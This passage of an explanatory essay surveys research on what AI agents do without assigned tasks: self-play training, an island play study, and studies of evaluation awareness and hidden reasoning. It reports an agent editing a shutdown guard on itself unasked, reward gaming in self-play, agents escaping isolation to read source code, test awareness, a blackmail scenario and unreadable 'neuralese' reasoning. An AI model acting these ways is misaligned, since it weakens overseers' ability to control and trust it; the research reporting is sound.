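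Audel also shut itself down by accident three times. The team added a guard to stop this, and two days later, while running tests nobody had requested, Audel found that a bug in the guard was also blocking legitimate shutdowns of other agents on the same machine. Audel narrowed the guard to cover only its own service, and the team adopted the change. This seems to have been an improvement, but nobody had asked Audel to edit a restriction on itself.

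Laude Institute chose which episodes to describe, and says it judges changes to Audel mainly by impression. It reports adopting more than 50 of Audel's code changes in about two weeks, but doesn't say how many were useless or how much time people spent checking them. Audel's activity therefore shows that a continuous agent can find useful work, but not that the agent is worth the resources it uses.

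All the projects in these episodes concerned the team's software or Audel's own. Audel's colleagues had supplied most of the material, and Audel had a codebase to test its ideas in. Szeider's agents had no such material or codebase, which may be one reason so many of them wrote about themselves.

### Is "do what you want" just another prompt?

One objection to these experiments is that telling agents they may do anything is still an instruction. Szeider's prompt also described the agents' own situation, which gave them a subject to write about. Nachkov and colleagues accept that "there is no absolute open-endedness", because the prompt and the software always constrain what an agent chooses.

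The rest comes largely from training. A language model starting a run has nothing like a resting person's hunger or memory of an unpaid bill to prompt it, so if it receives almost no text about what to do, it has to rely on habits from training. Nachkov and colleagues' agent wrote beginners' programs, and the DeepSeek model did unit conversions. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* says that training on human writing explains its results better than self-awareness does.

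The wording of the prompt can't be the whole explanation, since Szeider's six models behaved differently when given the same prompt. Bowman also tried to reproduce some darker, more prophetic conversations between models that had circulated online. His prompts steered the models towards this style, but the models produced almost none of it and kept ending up in bliss. Bowman and Fish said, however, that prompts with a different aim could avoid the bliss.

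Given this objection, the experiments can't show what a model would want if nothing influenced it, because something always influences a language model. But the activity still counts as undirected, since nobody told o3 to study ants.

Szeider replies that an operator who leaves an agent running overnight needs to know what it will do if the job finishes early, the instructions are ambiguous or something goes wrong. If a model reliably starts projects in these situations, it matters little whether the habit came from training. An email assistant with that habit might well contact suppliers, whereas one inclined to philosophise would be more likely to fill its notes with reflections on its role.

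This works only if habits carry over from experiments to real use. The safety tests in which Opus 4 drifted into spiritual language during assigned tasks suggest that they sometimes do. But Opus 4.1 philosophised in all three of Szeider's runs and then spent its free week in the AI Village on Sudoku. Szeider's results would not have predicted how it behaved with a web browser and other agents around.

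A better test would put a model in the harness it will actually use, record what it does with free time, and then give it jobs that end early or have missing instructions. If it behaved the same way in both cases, developers could use the free-time runs to predict what it will do when a job leaves it without instructions. They would have to repeat the test for each new model, since Claude's favourite subject changed in less than a year.

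## Can an agent learn from problems it sets itself?

Szeider's agents designed algorithms and ran experiments on themselves, but nobody tested whether they were better at anything afterwards. An agent might learn from such projects with or without a reward.

When an agent is trained with a reward, the training system scores its problems and answers, then adjusts its weights to produce more of what scored well. The agent may choose each problem, but the people who designed the score have decided what counts as progress. Without a reward, the weights can stay the same, and anything the agent learns has to go into its notes. The agent must also judge for itself what is worth trying and whether each attempt worked.

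### From board games to programming problems

*Self-play* is training in which a system generates its own opponents or problems. DeepMind's AlphaZero, the best-known example, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. The rules determine who won, so each game gives the program a reliable reward without a human teacher. Its opponent improves along with it, so the games stay challenging.

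A programming problem has no opponent, so researchers divide the work between a *proposer*, which sets problems, and a *solver*, which attempts them. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trace this idea to the early 2000s, when Jürgen Schmidhuber explored having one program invent questions for another. In their own system, a single language model plays both roles.

Each problem involves a short Python program, an input and the output the program produces. The system hides one of the three, and the model has to supply it. If the program doubles a number, for example, the model might have to predict the output for 3, find an input that gives 10, or write the program from examples such as "3 gives 6".

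Training repeats four steps:

1. The model reads a few of its earlier problems and writes a new one. The prompt asks for something different from the examples.
2. The system runs the program twice. It rejects the problem if the program crashes, gives two different outputs or uses software packages that could do damage.
3. The model attempts the problem several times, and Python checks its answers.
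4. The system updates the model's weights, with one reward for setting the problem and another for solving it.

The proposer's reward depends on the *solve rate*, the share of attempts that succeed:

proposer's reward = 1 − solve rate, or 0 if the solve rate is 0 or 1

| Solve rate | Proposer's reward | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | The problem may be impossible |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | Hard, but the model sometimes succeeds |
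| 0.75 | 0.25 | The model has little left to learn |
| 1 | 0 | The model can already do it |

The formula gives the highest reward to the hardest problems that the model can still occasionally solve, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. If the model makes eight attempts at each problem, the reward is 0.875 for a problem it solves once and 0.5 for one it solves four times.

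The "zero" in the name means people supplied no problems for this stage of training. The researchers gave the system one starting example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and say it could have started without one. The models had already learned from a great deal of human writing and code.

### What Absolute Zero achieved

Zhao and colleagues tested their models on standard coding and maths problems written by people. Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a programming model with 7 billion parameters, improved from 56.6 to 61.6 percent on coding and from 23.9 to 39.1 percent on maths. The maths result is surprising because the model had practised only on programs.

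Its combined average was 50.4 percent. The best comparable model trained on human-made problems used 57,000 examples and averaged 48.6 percent. Some models trained on human-made maths problems still scored higher in maths, at up to 45.8 percent.

Larger models gained more. The combined average rose by 5.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter model, 10.2 for the 7-billion-parameter one and 13.2 for a 14-billion-parameter one. Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model from another family, gained only 3.2 points, while an existing method that uses human-made problems raised its score by 4.5.

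Most of the improvement came from practice on problems that Python could check, and learning to set better problems contributed little. In one test, the researchers rewarded a general 7-billion-parameter model only for solving problems and did not train it to propose them. Its average score rose from 39.8 to 45.4 percent, compared with 46.8 percent when they rewarded both proposing and solving.

During training, the Llama model also wrote in one reasoning trace that the aim was "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans", which Zhao and colleagues call an "uh-oh moment". They saw several such traces and concluded that such systems still need human oversight. A few odd passages from a small model are weak evidence that it had any such aim.

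*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports a more systematic test, in which the safety scores of two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models fell after 200 steps of Absolute Zero training. The reward covers only difficulty, correctness and format, so the training does nothing to preserve other desirable behaviour.

### Why the gains level off

Researchers soon extended the method. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the field, R-Zero trains a proposer and solver together without problems supplied by humans, and Agent0 does the same for agents that use tools. R-Zero relies on how consistently the solver gives the same answer, rather than on an outside check.

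These systems tend to improve quickly and then slow down. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), which applied self-play to agents that search for information, the solver gained most of its ability early, and later rounds brought only small refinements. *R-Diverse* (2026) reports that training often collapses after early gains. One reason it gives is that new problems can look different while requiring the same reasoning. Comparing only the wording of problems doesn't detect this repetition, and comparing problems only within the same round may let old ones keep coming back.

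*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) also found that the proposer's problems stopped developing early, around when the solver stopped improving. The paper suggests that language differs from games here because nothing like the rules of chess can verify a question written in ordinary language.

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, tested how much this kind of check matters. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to set itself Python programs and predict their output. In some training runs, a filter rejected programs that failed or gave different outputs when run twice. In others, the system accepted almost any program. They also varied whether they rewarded the solver for correct answers or only for consistent ones.

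A repeat of the experiment used a programming language with only 15 operations, in which every valid program has exactly one answer, to check whether the quirks of Python had affected the results.

| | Python accuracy (%) | Tiny language accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14 | 53 |
| Filter, reward for correct answers | 71 | 61 |
| Filter, reward for consistency | 67 | 60–63 |
| No filter, reward for correct answers | below 1 | 50–58 |
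| No filter, reward for consistency | below 1 | 18–38 |

The consistency reward compares 16 answers to the same problem. Each answer's reward is the share of the 16 that match it. If all 16 answers are "7", each earns the full reward of 1, even if the correct answer is 12. Without the filter, the model learned to give matching answers whether or not they were correct. Within about 200 steps of training on Python, it was earning nearly the maximum reward with almost no correct answers.

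Rewarding correct answers did not prevent collapse in Python, because the proposer began writing programs with no stable answer, such as ones that depended on the order in which Python happened to list items. In the tiny language, which rules out such programs, the solver kept its original ability but hardly improved.

Letting a few failing programs through the filter could also do damage that barely showed in the test score. When Pu and colleagues let through 5 percent of the failing programs, the gap between the solver's reward and its accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but its test score fell only from 67.4 to 66.8 percent. A developer who watched only the test score would have missed this early warning. When 40 percent were let through, the test score was 0.4 percent.

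The filter prevented collapse, but progress still plateaued. Late in training, fewer than 1 percent of the proposer's problems were usable, mainly because the rest were no longer at a suitable difficulty. In one run, new problems drove rapid improvement for about 160 steps. Replaying stored problems then gave slower gains until about step 440, when progress stopped.

### Difficult problems can be useless

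The proposer can also exploit its reward by writing problems that are hard in unhelpful ways. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) found this in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to prove 3,323 theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

For each theorem that the solver had not yet proved, the proposer wrote an easier, related one as practice. A third copy of the model, the *guide*, scored the practice theorem for relevance and clarity. The proposer's reward was the product of this score and one for difficulty:

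reward = difficulty score × guide score

Without the guide, the proposer increasingly wrote statements whose conclusions joined alternatives with "or". The share of its statements with such conclusions rose above 80 percent, compared with fewer than 10 percent of the original theorems. Its conclusions also became nearly ten times as long as the originals. The solver could prove many of these statements, but they helped it less with the theorems it was supposed to learn to prove.

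With the guide, the model appeared on course to eventually prove 67.1 percent of the theorems, compared with 65.5 percent without it. The difference of 1.6 points is small, though it is above the 1.1 points below which the researchers advise caution. After 200 rounds, the model had proved more of the theorems than a related model with 671 billion parameters did in four attempts at each. But by then, the smaller model had trained on these theorems and made about 1,600 attempts at each.

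Access to the unproved theorems mattered more than the guide. In a version where the proposer did not see them and was rewarded only for difficulty, the solver did no better than one that practised on the original theorems alone. This version gave the model the most freedom to choose its problems. But Bailey and colleagues measured success only on the theorems they had chosen, so the model could have improved at something they didn't test.

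Self-play can also continue after a model has learned all it can from its own problems. According to *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026), further training then behaves like *self-distillation*, in which a model learns to imitate its own output.

### Curiosity without a reward

Researchers have also tried to build agents that explore out of something like curiosity. In *intrinsic motivation*, an agent's reward depends on its own experience, such as how wrong its predictions are or how quickly they are improving. An agent rewarded for wrong predictions could watch random static forever, because it would never learn to predict the static. Rewarding improvement avoids this, since the agent would eventually move on when its predictions didn't get better.

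In both cases, a designer still chose what to reward. In *Is this machine playing?*, published in October 2026, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) removed the reward altogether. They placed 13 agents on identical simulated islands, one per island, for 30 hours.

Clawblox's project web page, *Is this Machine Playing?*, describes a 110-metre island with raised platforms, 12 cubes, a rock and a ring. The researchers called each agent Eko and ran it on Claude Opus 4.7 in the Claude Code harness. An agent received the position and shape of everything around it as text, and could move, stop, jump, and pick up, place or throw things. Throwing the rock hard enough created more cubes, but nobody told the agents this.

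The researchers gave the agents no task, score or reward. A file described Eko as curious, easily bored and fond of exploring and learning. Each session began with the word "Begin". Whenever an agent stopped, the harness prompted it to continue doing whatever it wanted.

Every hour, the harness cleared the agent's context window and returned the objects on the island to their starting positions. The agent's own files survived, including one for past events and one for knowledge and techniques. Its weights never changed, so anything it learned could carry over to the next hour only through those files.

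Cloos and colleagues isolated each run from the internet and from the other runs. In early trials without this isolation, agents read the island's source code, found parallel runs and interacted with them. Some worked out that they were in an experiment. The researchers recommend contained and monitored settings for agents like these.

### What the agents did

Eight of the 13 agents climbed the Spire, the highest point on the island. One got there in its second hour and another only in its thirtieth. The Spire was too high to reach by jumping alone, so each had to build a way up. Three stacked cubes against its side, and five used the rock as a step.

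Agent 9 spelled out "EKO" in 31 cubes, set up ten cubes as bowling pins, and threw others through the ring as if playing basketball. In its fifth hour, it accidentally threw the ring into the sea, then built a stone heart in memory of the ring. Agent 12 spent most of its time arranging cubes on the ground. It made a new figure nearly every hour, and its figures included a butterfly, an anchor and a sailboat. It also wrote a program to lay out a Christmas tree.

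Sometimes the agents did nothing. After building a spiral galaxy, agent 9 wrote "Resting on the edge of my galaxy". When asked to continue, it replied several times with only a full stop.

Unlike Szeider's agents, the island agents had objects to move and a world that responded, and they spent much of their time interacting with both. An agent's surroundings probably influence what it does when it is free to choose.

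### Were they playing?

Cloos and colleagues looked for four signs of play, drawn from research on people and animals:

- *Self-created rules.* Agent 1 placed eight cubes around a structure and hopped from cube to cube all the way round, with the rule that it must not touch the ground.
- *Repetition with variation.* The same agent began by throwing and catching a cube. Over later hours, it added height, timing rules and more objects until it was juggling.
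- *Make-believe.* Agent 10 arranged 12 cubes as a clock face. When the real time reached 16:00, it stood at four o'clock as the hour hand.
- *Goals held lightly.* The agents pursued goals that served no further purpose, and could change or abandon them.

In one example of activity for its own sake, agent 10 recorded 50 cycles of juggling two cubes, then noticed they had taken only 2.4 seconds. A single throw took about 2.6 seconds to come down, so its program must have been grabbing the cubes back just after releasing them. The agent cancelled the record, corrected the timing and completed ten real cycles in 30.7 seconds. Nobody had asked for a juggling record, so the agent had nothing obvious to gain from correcting it. But a model trained to write reliable programs might check its results this way without any inclination to play.

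A language model searched the records for episodes with at least one of the four signs. It found 495 in the 13 main runs, about 38 per agent. The standard was fairly low, because a new goal that the agent had set itself could count as the first sign, and the agents had no assigned task, so almost any new project would qualify.

Another comparison used Claude Opus 5 as the judge. Over ten hours, agents running on Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high on each sign as agents running on the smaller Haiku 4.5. Each score was a total over all episodes, so an agent that did more would score higher even if its individual activities were no more playful. The judge came from the same company as the models it rated, and human observers might have judged the activities differently.

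Cloos and colleagues use "play" to describe behaviour and leave open whether the agents enjoyed any of it.

### Did the agents become more capable?

To test whether the agents had learned anything useful, the researchers gave them four goals, with an hour for each in a fresh copy of the island. They compared the 13 agents with 13 others that used the same model but had no notes from earlier sessions.

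| Goal | Agents with 30 hours' experience | Agents with no experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the most was 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the most was 6 |
| Put objects on the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing a platform | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | Similar scores | Similar scores |

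The 12 cubes are enough for only two five-block towers, so building a third requires making more cubes with the rock. Almost all the experienced agents had discovered how to do this during their 30 hours. If experience made no difference, a gap as large as 8 to 2 would arise by chance about 4 percent of the time.

The tallest-tower result may mean an inexperienced agent could learn all it needed within the hour. But experience seems to have made two of the agents worse, since their towers were only four blocks high, lower than any inexperienced agent's.

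Some agents also discovered a technique that the researchers didn't know was possible. Agent 1 found that a block it threw upwards while jumping rose to a height of 32.24, compared with 19.55 when it threw from standing. It suspected that the block was picking up some of the agent's upward speed. If so, a block thrown on the way down from a jump should not rise as high as one thrown from standing. When Agent 1 tried this, the block reached only 16.27, which ruled out the simpler explanation that jumping helped only because the block was released from higher up.

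The island's program confirms the idea:

block's velocity = throw velocity + 6 upwards + 0.35 × agent's velocity

A coding model had added the last term when it wrote the program, without instructions from the researchers. Six of the 13 agents discovered its effect and tested it.

The agents' explanations were not always this good. One agent concluded that the ring flew further because of its aerodynamic shape, although the simulation has no air.

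### Changing what an agent remembers

The experienced agents differed from the others only in their files, but comparing whole files can't show which notes made the difference. Cloos and colleagues therefore deleted every mention of one piece of knowledge from each of three agents' files. They tested each agent on every goal five times with the original files and five times with the edited ones.

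After Agent 2 lost its notes on making cubes with the rock, the number of towers it built fell from six to two, while its results on the other goals did not change significantly. The model was the same before and after, so this is good evidence that the skill was stored in the notes.

After Agent 1 lost its notes on how to throw while jumping, it took 19 minutes to land a block on the Spire instead of 60 seconds. But when it was allowed to climb, it put more objects there without the notes than it had with them, probably because it went back to carrying them up and placing them, which was slower but more reliable. So the notes, though correct, had led it to use a worse method for that goal.

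Agent 7 falsely believed that it couldn't stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them into position instead. When the researchers deleted this belief from its notes, the agent built significantly taller towers. Like Claude's note about the wrong side of Mt. Moon, the belief had kept the agent from using an ability it already had.

Agent 12 recorded as "verified" that jumping was useless for climbing, and added that trying to climb was a dead end. It never got onto a raised platform in its 30 hours or in the later tests, though other agents with the same body climbed regularly. Agent 12 could have discovered its mistake by trying again on the island, but its note discouraged it from doing so.

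Absolute Zero has some protection against this kind of mistake, because Python checks the answers before the system rewards them. On the island, an agent that recorded a wrong conclusion could keep using it unless it tested the conclusion again. The agents rarely deleted anything from their files.

### Would other agents do the same?

A prompt influences an agent even when it leaves the agent free, and this one also described the agent as curious. To see how much that mattered, the researchers ran five more agents without the curiosity file and with much shorter instructions. These agents took up a similar range of activities.

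Agents without the curiosity file still received some encouragement. The harness prompted them to continue doing whatever they wanted, and the knowledge file came with instructions to record techniques and mistakes, and to note what would confirm or refute a hypothesis. Those instructions could have encouraged the agents to experiment. The later tests of ability used only agents that had received the curiosity file, so the tests don't show whether agents without it learned as much.

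The choice of model made a clearer difference. Cloos and colleagues ran five agents on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five on Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, all with the curiosity file. Both groups took up far fewer activities than the agents running on Claude. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents recorded building a tower, none of the Kimi agents recorded making patterns on the ground, and one agent across the two groups recorded reaching the Spire. The GPT-5.5 agents also spent more of their time resting or working on their files.

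Each model ran in its own company's coding harness, which may account for some of the difference. Either way, giving a model 30 hours of freedom doesn't reliably lead to varied exploration.

### Is free exploration better than practice?

The agents' undirected activity on the island had a measured benefit, unlike the resting activity in Krishna and colleagues' networks. But the inexperienced agents had spent no time on the island. Almost any 30 hours there might have taught an agent something useful, so the comparison doesn't show that play caused the improvement.

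The study had no group that spent 30 hours on assigned practice, such as stacking and throwing, and no group that spent them exploring the island to write a guide to it. Either group might have learned more in the same time. Agent 12, for example, would have been less likely to dismiss climbing if someone had told it to practise. The tests also took place on the same island, so they don't show whether what the agents learned would help them elsewhere.

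A practice schedule can include only skills its designers have thought of, so it would have left out throwing while jumping. This is the best reason in the study to expect free exploration to add something. It isn't conclusive, because some of the inexperienced agents also threw a block onto the Spire within an hour of being told to try.

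## Do models think about things their task did not call for?

A model can also produce something nobody asked for while it works on an assigned task, much as a person adding up a bill may start to wonder when the shop closes. The model may write this content in its reasoning trace, where anyone with access can read it. Or the content may exist only in the model's *activations*, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network computes during a forward pass.

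In both places, researchers have looked hardest for thoughts about whether the model is being tested. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, the test doesn't show how it will behave the rest of the time. These thoughts also fit the definition of undirected activity, since a user who asks for a bug fix hasn't asked the model to consider whether the request is a test.

### What models write in their reasoning traces

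OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often reasoning traces showed signs that a model thought it was being evaluated, based on 54,218 coding tasks from the company's own past work. For each task, OpenAI kept the earlier conversation, had a new model write the last turn again and used another model to imitate the software tools' responses. The signs appeared in 9.6 percent of Astra's runs and 2.8 percent of runs by an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 0.76 percent in the original sessions.

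Astra was right to be suspicious in the simulation, and the imitation tools may have revealed the simulation to it. When a judge model compared Astra's runs with the original sessions, it picked the simulated one as real 42.6 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for a perfect imitation. The original sessions were real work, so any suspicion there was mistaken. The rate of suspicion in those sessions is a better guide to ordinary use, although they came from several different models.

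Rates are much higher in tests designed to tempt a model into misbehaving. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Astra wrote about being tested in 41.1 percent of runs at one high reasoning setting and 50.6 percent at the maximum. Longer traces may explain part of the increase, because they give the model more room to mention testing. Apollo had already reported in May 2026, on its page *Scheming research*, that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate it had seen until then.

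Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found far less in six openly available models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They asked the models 1,000 questions from an honesty test, three times each, and had GPT-5.4 score every output from 0 (no awareness) to 3 (the model changes its strategy because of the test). They told it to choose the lower score when unsure. In the model with the highest rate, 6.1 percent of outputs scored above 0, and nearly all of those were "weak or ambiguous".

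| Model | What it was working on | Runs with written test awareness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Tests for deception | 14 (alignment tests specifically) |
| GPT-5.5 | Tests for deception and sabotage | 27.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Tests for deception and sabotage | 41.1 to 50.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Simulated coding tasks | 2.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Simulated coding tasks | 9.6 |
| Several models | Real coding tasks | 0.76 |
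| Six open models | Honesty questions | 0.2 to 6.1 |

The judges, instructions and material all differed, so the table can't be used to rank the models. The same model's rate can change more than fourfold from one task to another.

Models also write about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario they were given. OpenAI calls this reasoning *metagaming*, by analogy with a tabletop player who uses knowledge from outside the game. Examples include test awareness and guessing how a grader will score the answer. In a hacking test that OpenAI had baited with an off-limits server, Astra's metagaming was largely about whether the task was deliberately impossible.

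The problems in the same test resembled those that OpenAI's agents had been working on when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In a sample of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs, 43 percent contained speculation about whether other agents were present and could be contacted. The figure for Astra was under 4 percent, and Astra arguably tried to make contact in 0.2 percent of cases.

Across all of Apollo Research's tests of GPT-5, there was less deception in runs where the model wrote more about being tested. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* attributes this to differences between the test scenarios rather than to the model's awareness of being tested. Some scenarios were both easier to recognise as tests and less likely to produce deception. Within a single scenario, there was no consistent link between awareness and deception.

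### How researchers look for unwritten content

A model can register something without writing it down, so researchers also examine activations directly. The simplest tool is a *linear probe*, which treats a concept as a direction in the space of possible activations. Heidari and colleagues built theirs from 16 pairs of short prompts. One prompt in each pair resembled "You are talking to a real user:" and the other "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". For each layer, they computed

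v = average of (activation after the user prompt − activation after the evaluator prompt)

score of a new prompt = its activation · v ÷ length of v

A low score means the activation lies towards the evaluator side. The researchers then checked whether real chats scored higher than benchmark questions. Given one random chat and one random benchmark question, a useless probe ranks them correctly half the time and a perfect probe always does. At the best layer, every model's probe ranked them correctly more than 70 percent of the time.

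Random directions did not separate the two sets in this way, so the probe had found something specific. But a direction that tracked exam-like wording, rather than a belief about being tested, could also separate them, because benchmark questions tend to be tidier than real chats.

The probe's score barely predicted which outputs would mention a test. Its correlation with those mentions stayed below 0.19 in every model and layer, close to what random directions gave. This may be partly because so few outputs mentioned a test that any score would have had little to predict.

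*Steering* tests whether a direction has any effect by adding it to the model's activations as the model writes. When Heidari and colleagues pushed four models towards the evaluator side, the average awareness score rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points on the three-point scale. The direction can therefore influence what a model writes about tests, but this doesn't show that it does so without steering.

A probe finds only the concepts its builders chose to look for, while a *sparse autoencoder* doesn't require researchers to choose concepts in advance. It breaks each activation into a small number of features from a large learned dictionary, and researchers label each feature by reading the passages that activate it most. It can still miss concepts that its dictionary lacks.

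### Translating activations into sentences

A newer method has no fixed dictionary. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained copies of Claude to translate its activations into ordinary text:

1. The researchers run the model on some text and record one activation, h, usually from a layer about two thirds of the way through.
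2. A copy of the model, the *verbalizer*, receives h in place of a word and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
3. A second copy, the *reconstructor*, reads only that description and tries to produce the original activation. Its attempt is ĥ.
4. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that make the error small, and adjusts the reconstructor to make it smaller still.

error = ‖h − ĥ‖²

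variance explained = 1 − (average error ÷ average squared distance of h from the mean activation)

Guessing the mean would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The trained systems scored 0.6 to 0.8, so the descriptions contain much but not all of the information in an activation.

In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude learns that an engineer named Kyle plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him and never mentioned a test in its reasoning, but one description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

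That sentence came from the verbalizer, which can produce false claims. Given a text about Korean historical records, it named a particular source that the text did not contain. Its claims about general themes were more reliable than its claims about details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers could check claims about the text against the text itself, but they had no such check for a claim about what the model suspected.

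The training could also encourage false readings. The verbalizer initially wrote nonsense, so before the main training the researchers trained it on summaries by another Claude model, which they had asked to imagine what a language model "must be 'thinking about'". They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. The verbalizer might also add its own inferences. If an activation represented only "engineer, affair, shutdown", a capable verbalizer could infer that the story sounds contrived, and the reader would mistake that inference for the original model's.

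Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore changed how likely the model was to suspect a test and checked whether the descriptions changed too. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as showing test awareness if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test.

They first compared tests with real use. Of 50 real coding sessions, they flagged two, both conversations about designing evaluations, and took this 4 percent as a rough noise floor. In 10 of 16 sets of test transcripts, they flagged more than 5 percent, and in seven of those 10 the model had never written about being tested. Steering the model towards test awareness raised the rate of flagged transcripts on all six tests they tried, and steering it away lowered the rate. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 tests to sound more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same each time, although several of the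 falls were within the noise.

This is decent evidence that the descriptions track something real about test awareness. The percentages mean little, because they depend on the number of tokens sampled. If each of the verbalizer's descriptions had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of wrongly mentioning a test, sampling 50 tokens per transcript would flag about 5 percent of transcripts, and sampling 1,000 would flag about 63 percent.

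The method also misses cases. On the blackmail test, it detected awareness less often than the model wrote about it, because 50 tokens can easily miss a short remark in a response of several thousand. A similar gap appeared when Anthropic examined Claude Mythos Preview's activations before its release in April 2026. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the system card, the analysis found private consideration of being tested in about 29 percent of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. Of the individual turns, 6.5 percent showed only unwritten awareness, 0.8 percent showed only written awareness and 0.3 percent showed both. The internal analysis therefore missed most of the turns in which the model had written about being tested.

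Unrequested subjects other than tests also turn up. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. Descriptions of the model's internal activity showed it treating the user as a Russian speaker long before it replied, and before the one obvious cue, the word "vodka". It still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They later found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. Nobody had asked the model to guess the user's first language, but it had learned in training that guessing was useful.

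### Telling a model what to think about

Experiments that Anthropic first published in October 2025 tested whether a model can hold something in its activations while writing about something else. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) asked Claude models to copy out a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". In the comparison condition, the prompt told them not to think about the word.

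To get a direction for "aquariums", Lindsey recorded the model's activation just before it answered "Tell me about aquariums", and subtracted the average for other words. Each token of the copied sentence then received a score:

similarity = (activation · direction) ÷ (length of activation × length of direction)

A score of 1 means the two point the same way, and 0 means they are unrelated. In Claude Opus 4.1, similarity to "aquariums" was high on some tokens when the model was told to think about aquariums, and only slightly above zero when it was told not to. All the models tested had higher average scores in the "think" condition than in the "don't think" condition. In most of them, the "don't think" score was still higher than the score for unrelated words.

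*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) shows roughly how consistent this difference is in a model that processes images. The model described a photo in a fixed sentence after being told either to imagine something else or not to think about it. In the later layers, the "imagine" instruction produced a stronger match than the "don't think" instruction for 95 to 99 percent of concepts. For concepts that neither instruction mentioned, the figure was 35 to 59 percent, roughly chance level.

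Promising the model a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as instructing it to. Remarks such as "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums" produced a much smaller difference or none, so positive or negative wording alone doesn't explain the result. In Opus 4.1, but not in the older Claude 3 models, the word's representation had faded to its usual level by the last layer and could no longer affect the copied text.

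The experiment used few prompt formats, and a direction computed this way may have meanings other than the intended one. Lindsey suspects that the models use much the same mechanisms as when someone asks them to talk about a topic, which need not involve any awareness of their own states. The activity was also directed, because the prompt named the word and asked the model to think about it. The experiment does show that a model can represent a concept internally while writing an unrelated text, without the concept appearing in that text.

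The "don't think" condition is closer to undirected activity. People who try not to think of a white bear tend to think of it more, and Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, report a similar rebound in language models. After an instruction not to mention something, it became more accessible, especially when the text that followed was long or rich in meaning. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) compared this with simply mentioning the concept, and in general found

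mentioned > suppressed ≫ absent

where each term is how easily the concept can be recovered from the activations. Telling a model to suppress a concept weakened it but left far more than if the word had never appeared. That is what one would expect if the word in the prompt simply leaves a trace.

### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

A single forward pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how far a model can get with a hard problem before it must write something down. In *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, Hashim (2026) compares the reasoning trace to the scratchpad a person uses for a difficult sum. "Neuralese" is a nickname for doing this work in vectors. The model would pass a list of numbers from one step to the next, leaving no words to read.

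More could be hidden in a model that passes vectors between steps instead of written tokens, partly because a vector can hold more information. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits. A vector of 4,000 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, has room for 64,000 bits, though a network would not use all of it. The model could also reason for much longer without producing readable text. In an ordinary model with 100 layers, a chain of reasoning can run through at most about 100 layers before it has to pass through a written token. If the model passed vectors for 300 steps, the chain could run through 30,000 layers. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a measure of this kind as a proxy for how much step-by-step thinking a model can do without putting it into words.

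Fortune (2026) covered reports in September that Astra was a *looped transformer*, a model that runs some of its layers more than once before producing a token. Looping adds computation that people can't read, but the model still writes a reasoning trace. Several safety experts told Fortune they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, since other companies might extend the technique until no readable steps remained.

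Models can already do a good deal without writing down their reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra could complete many more tasks than earlier models when prevented from reasoning in writing. It also cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggesting that the length of task Astra can handle this way may have grown about tenfold. Astra therefore has more capacity for unwritten thoughts of any kind, but these results don't show whether it uses that capacity for anything its task didn't call for.

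### Leftover association or a second line of thought?

The most mundane explanation for most of these findings is that the content is either an association left over from the prompt or useful context. Tracking what kind of document it is reading helps a model predict text, and recognising a benchmark question may be as ordinary as recognising a recipe. Heidari and colleagues found that two models distinguished tests from ordinary chats to some extent before they were trained to act as assistants. On a well-known programming benchmark, the verbalizer's descriptions sometimes just named the benchmark's format.

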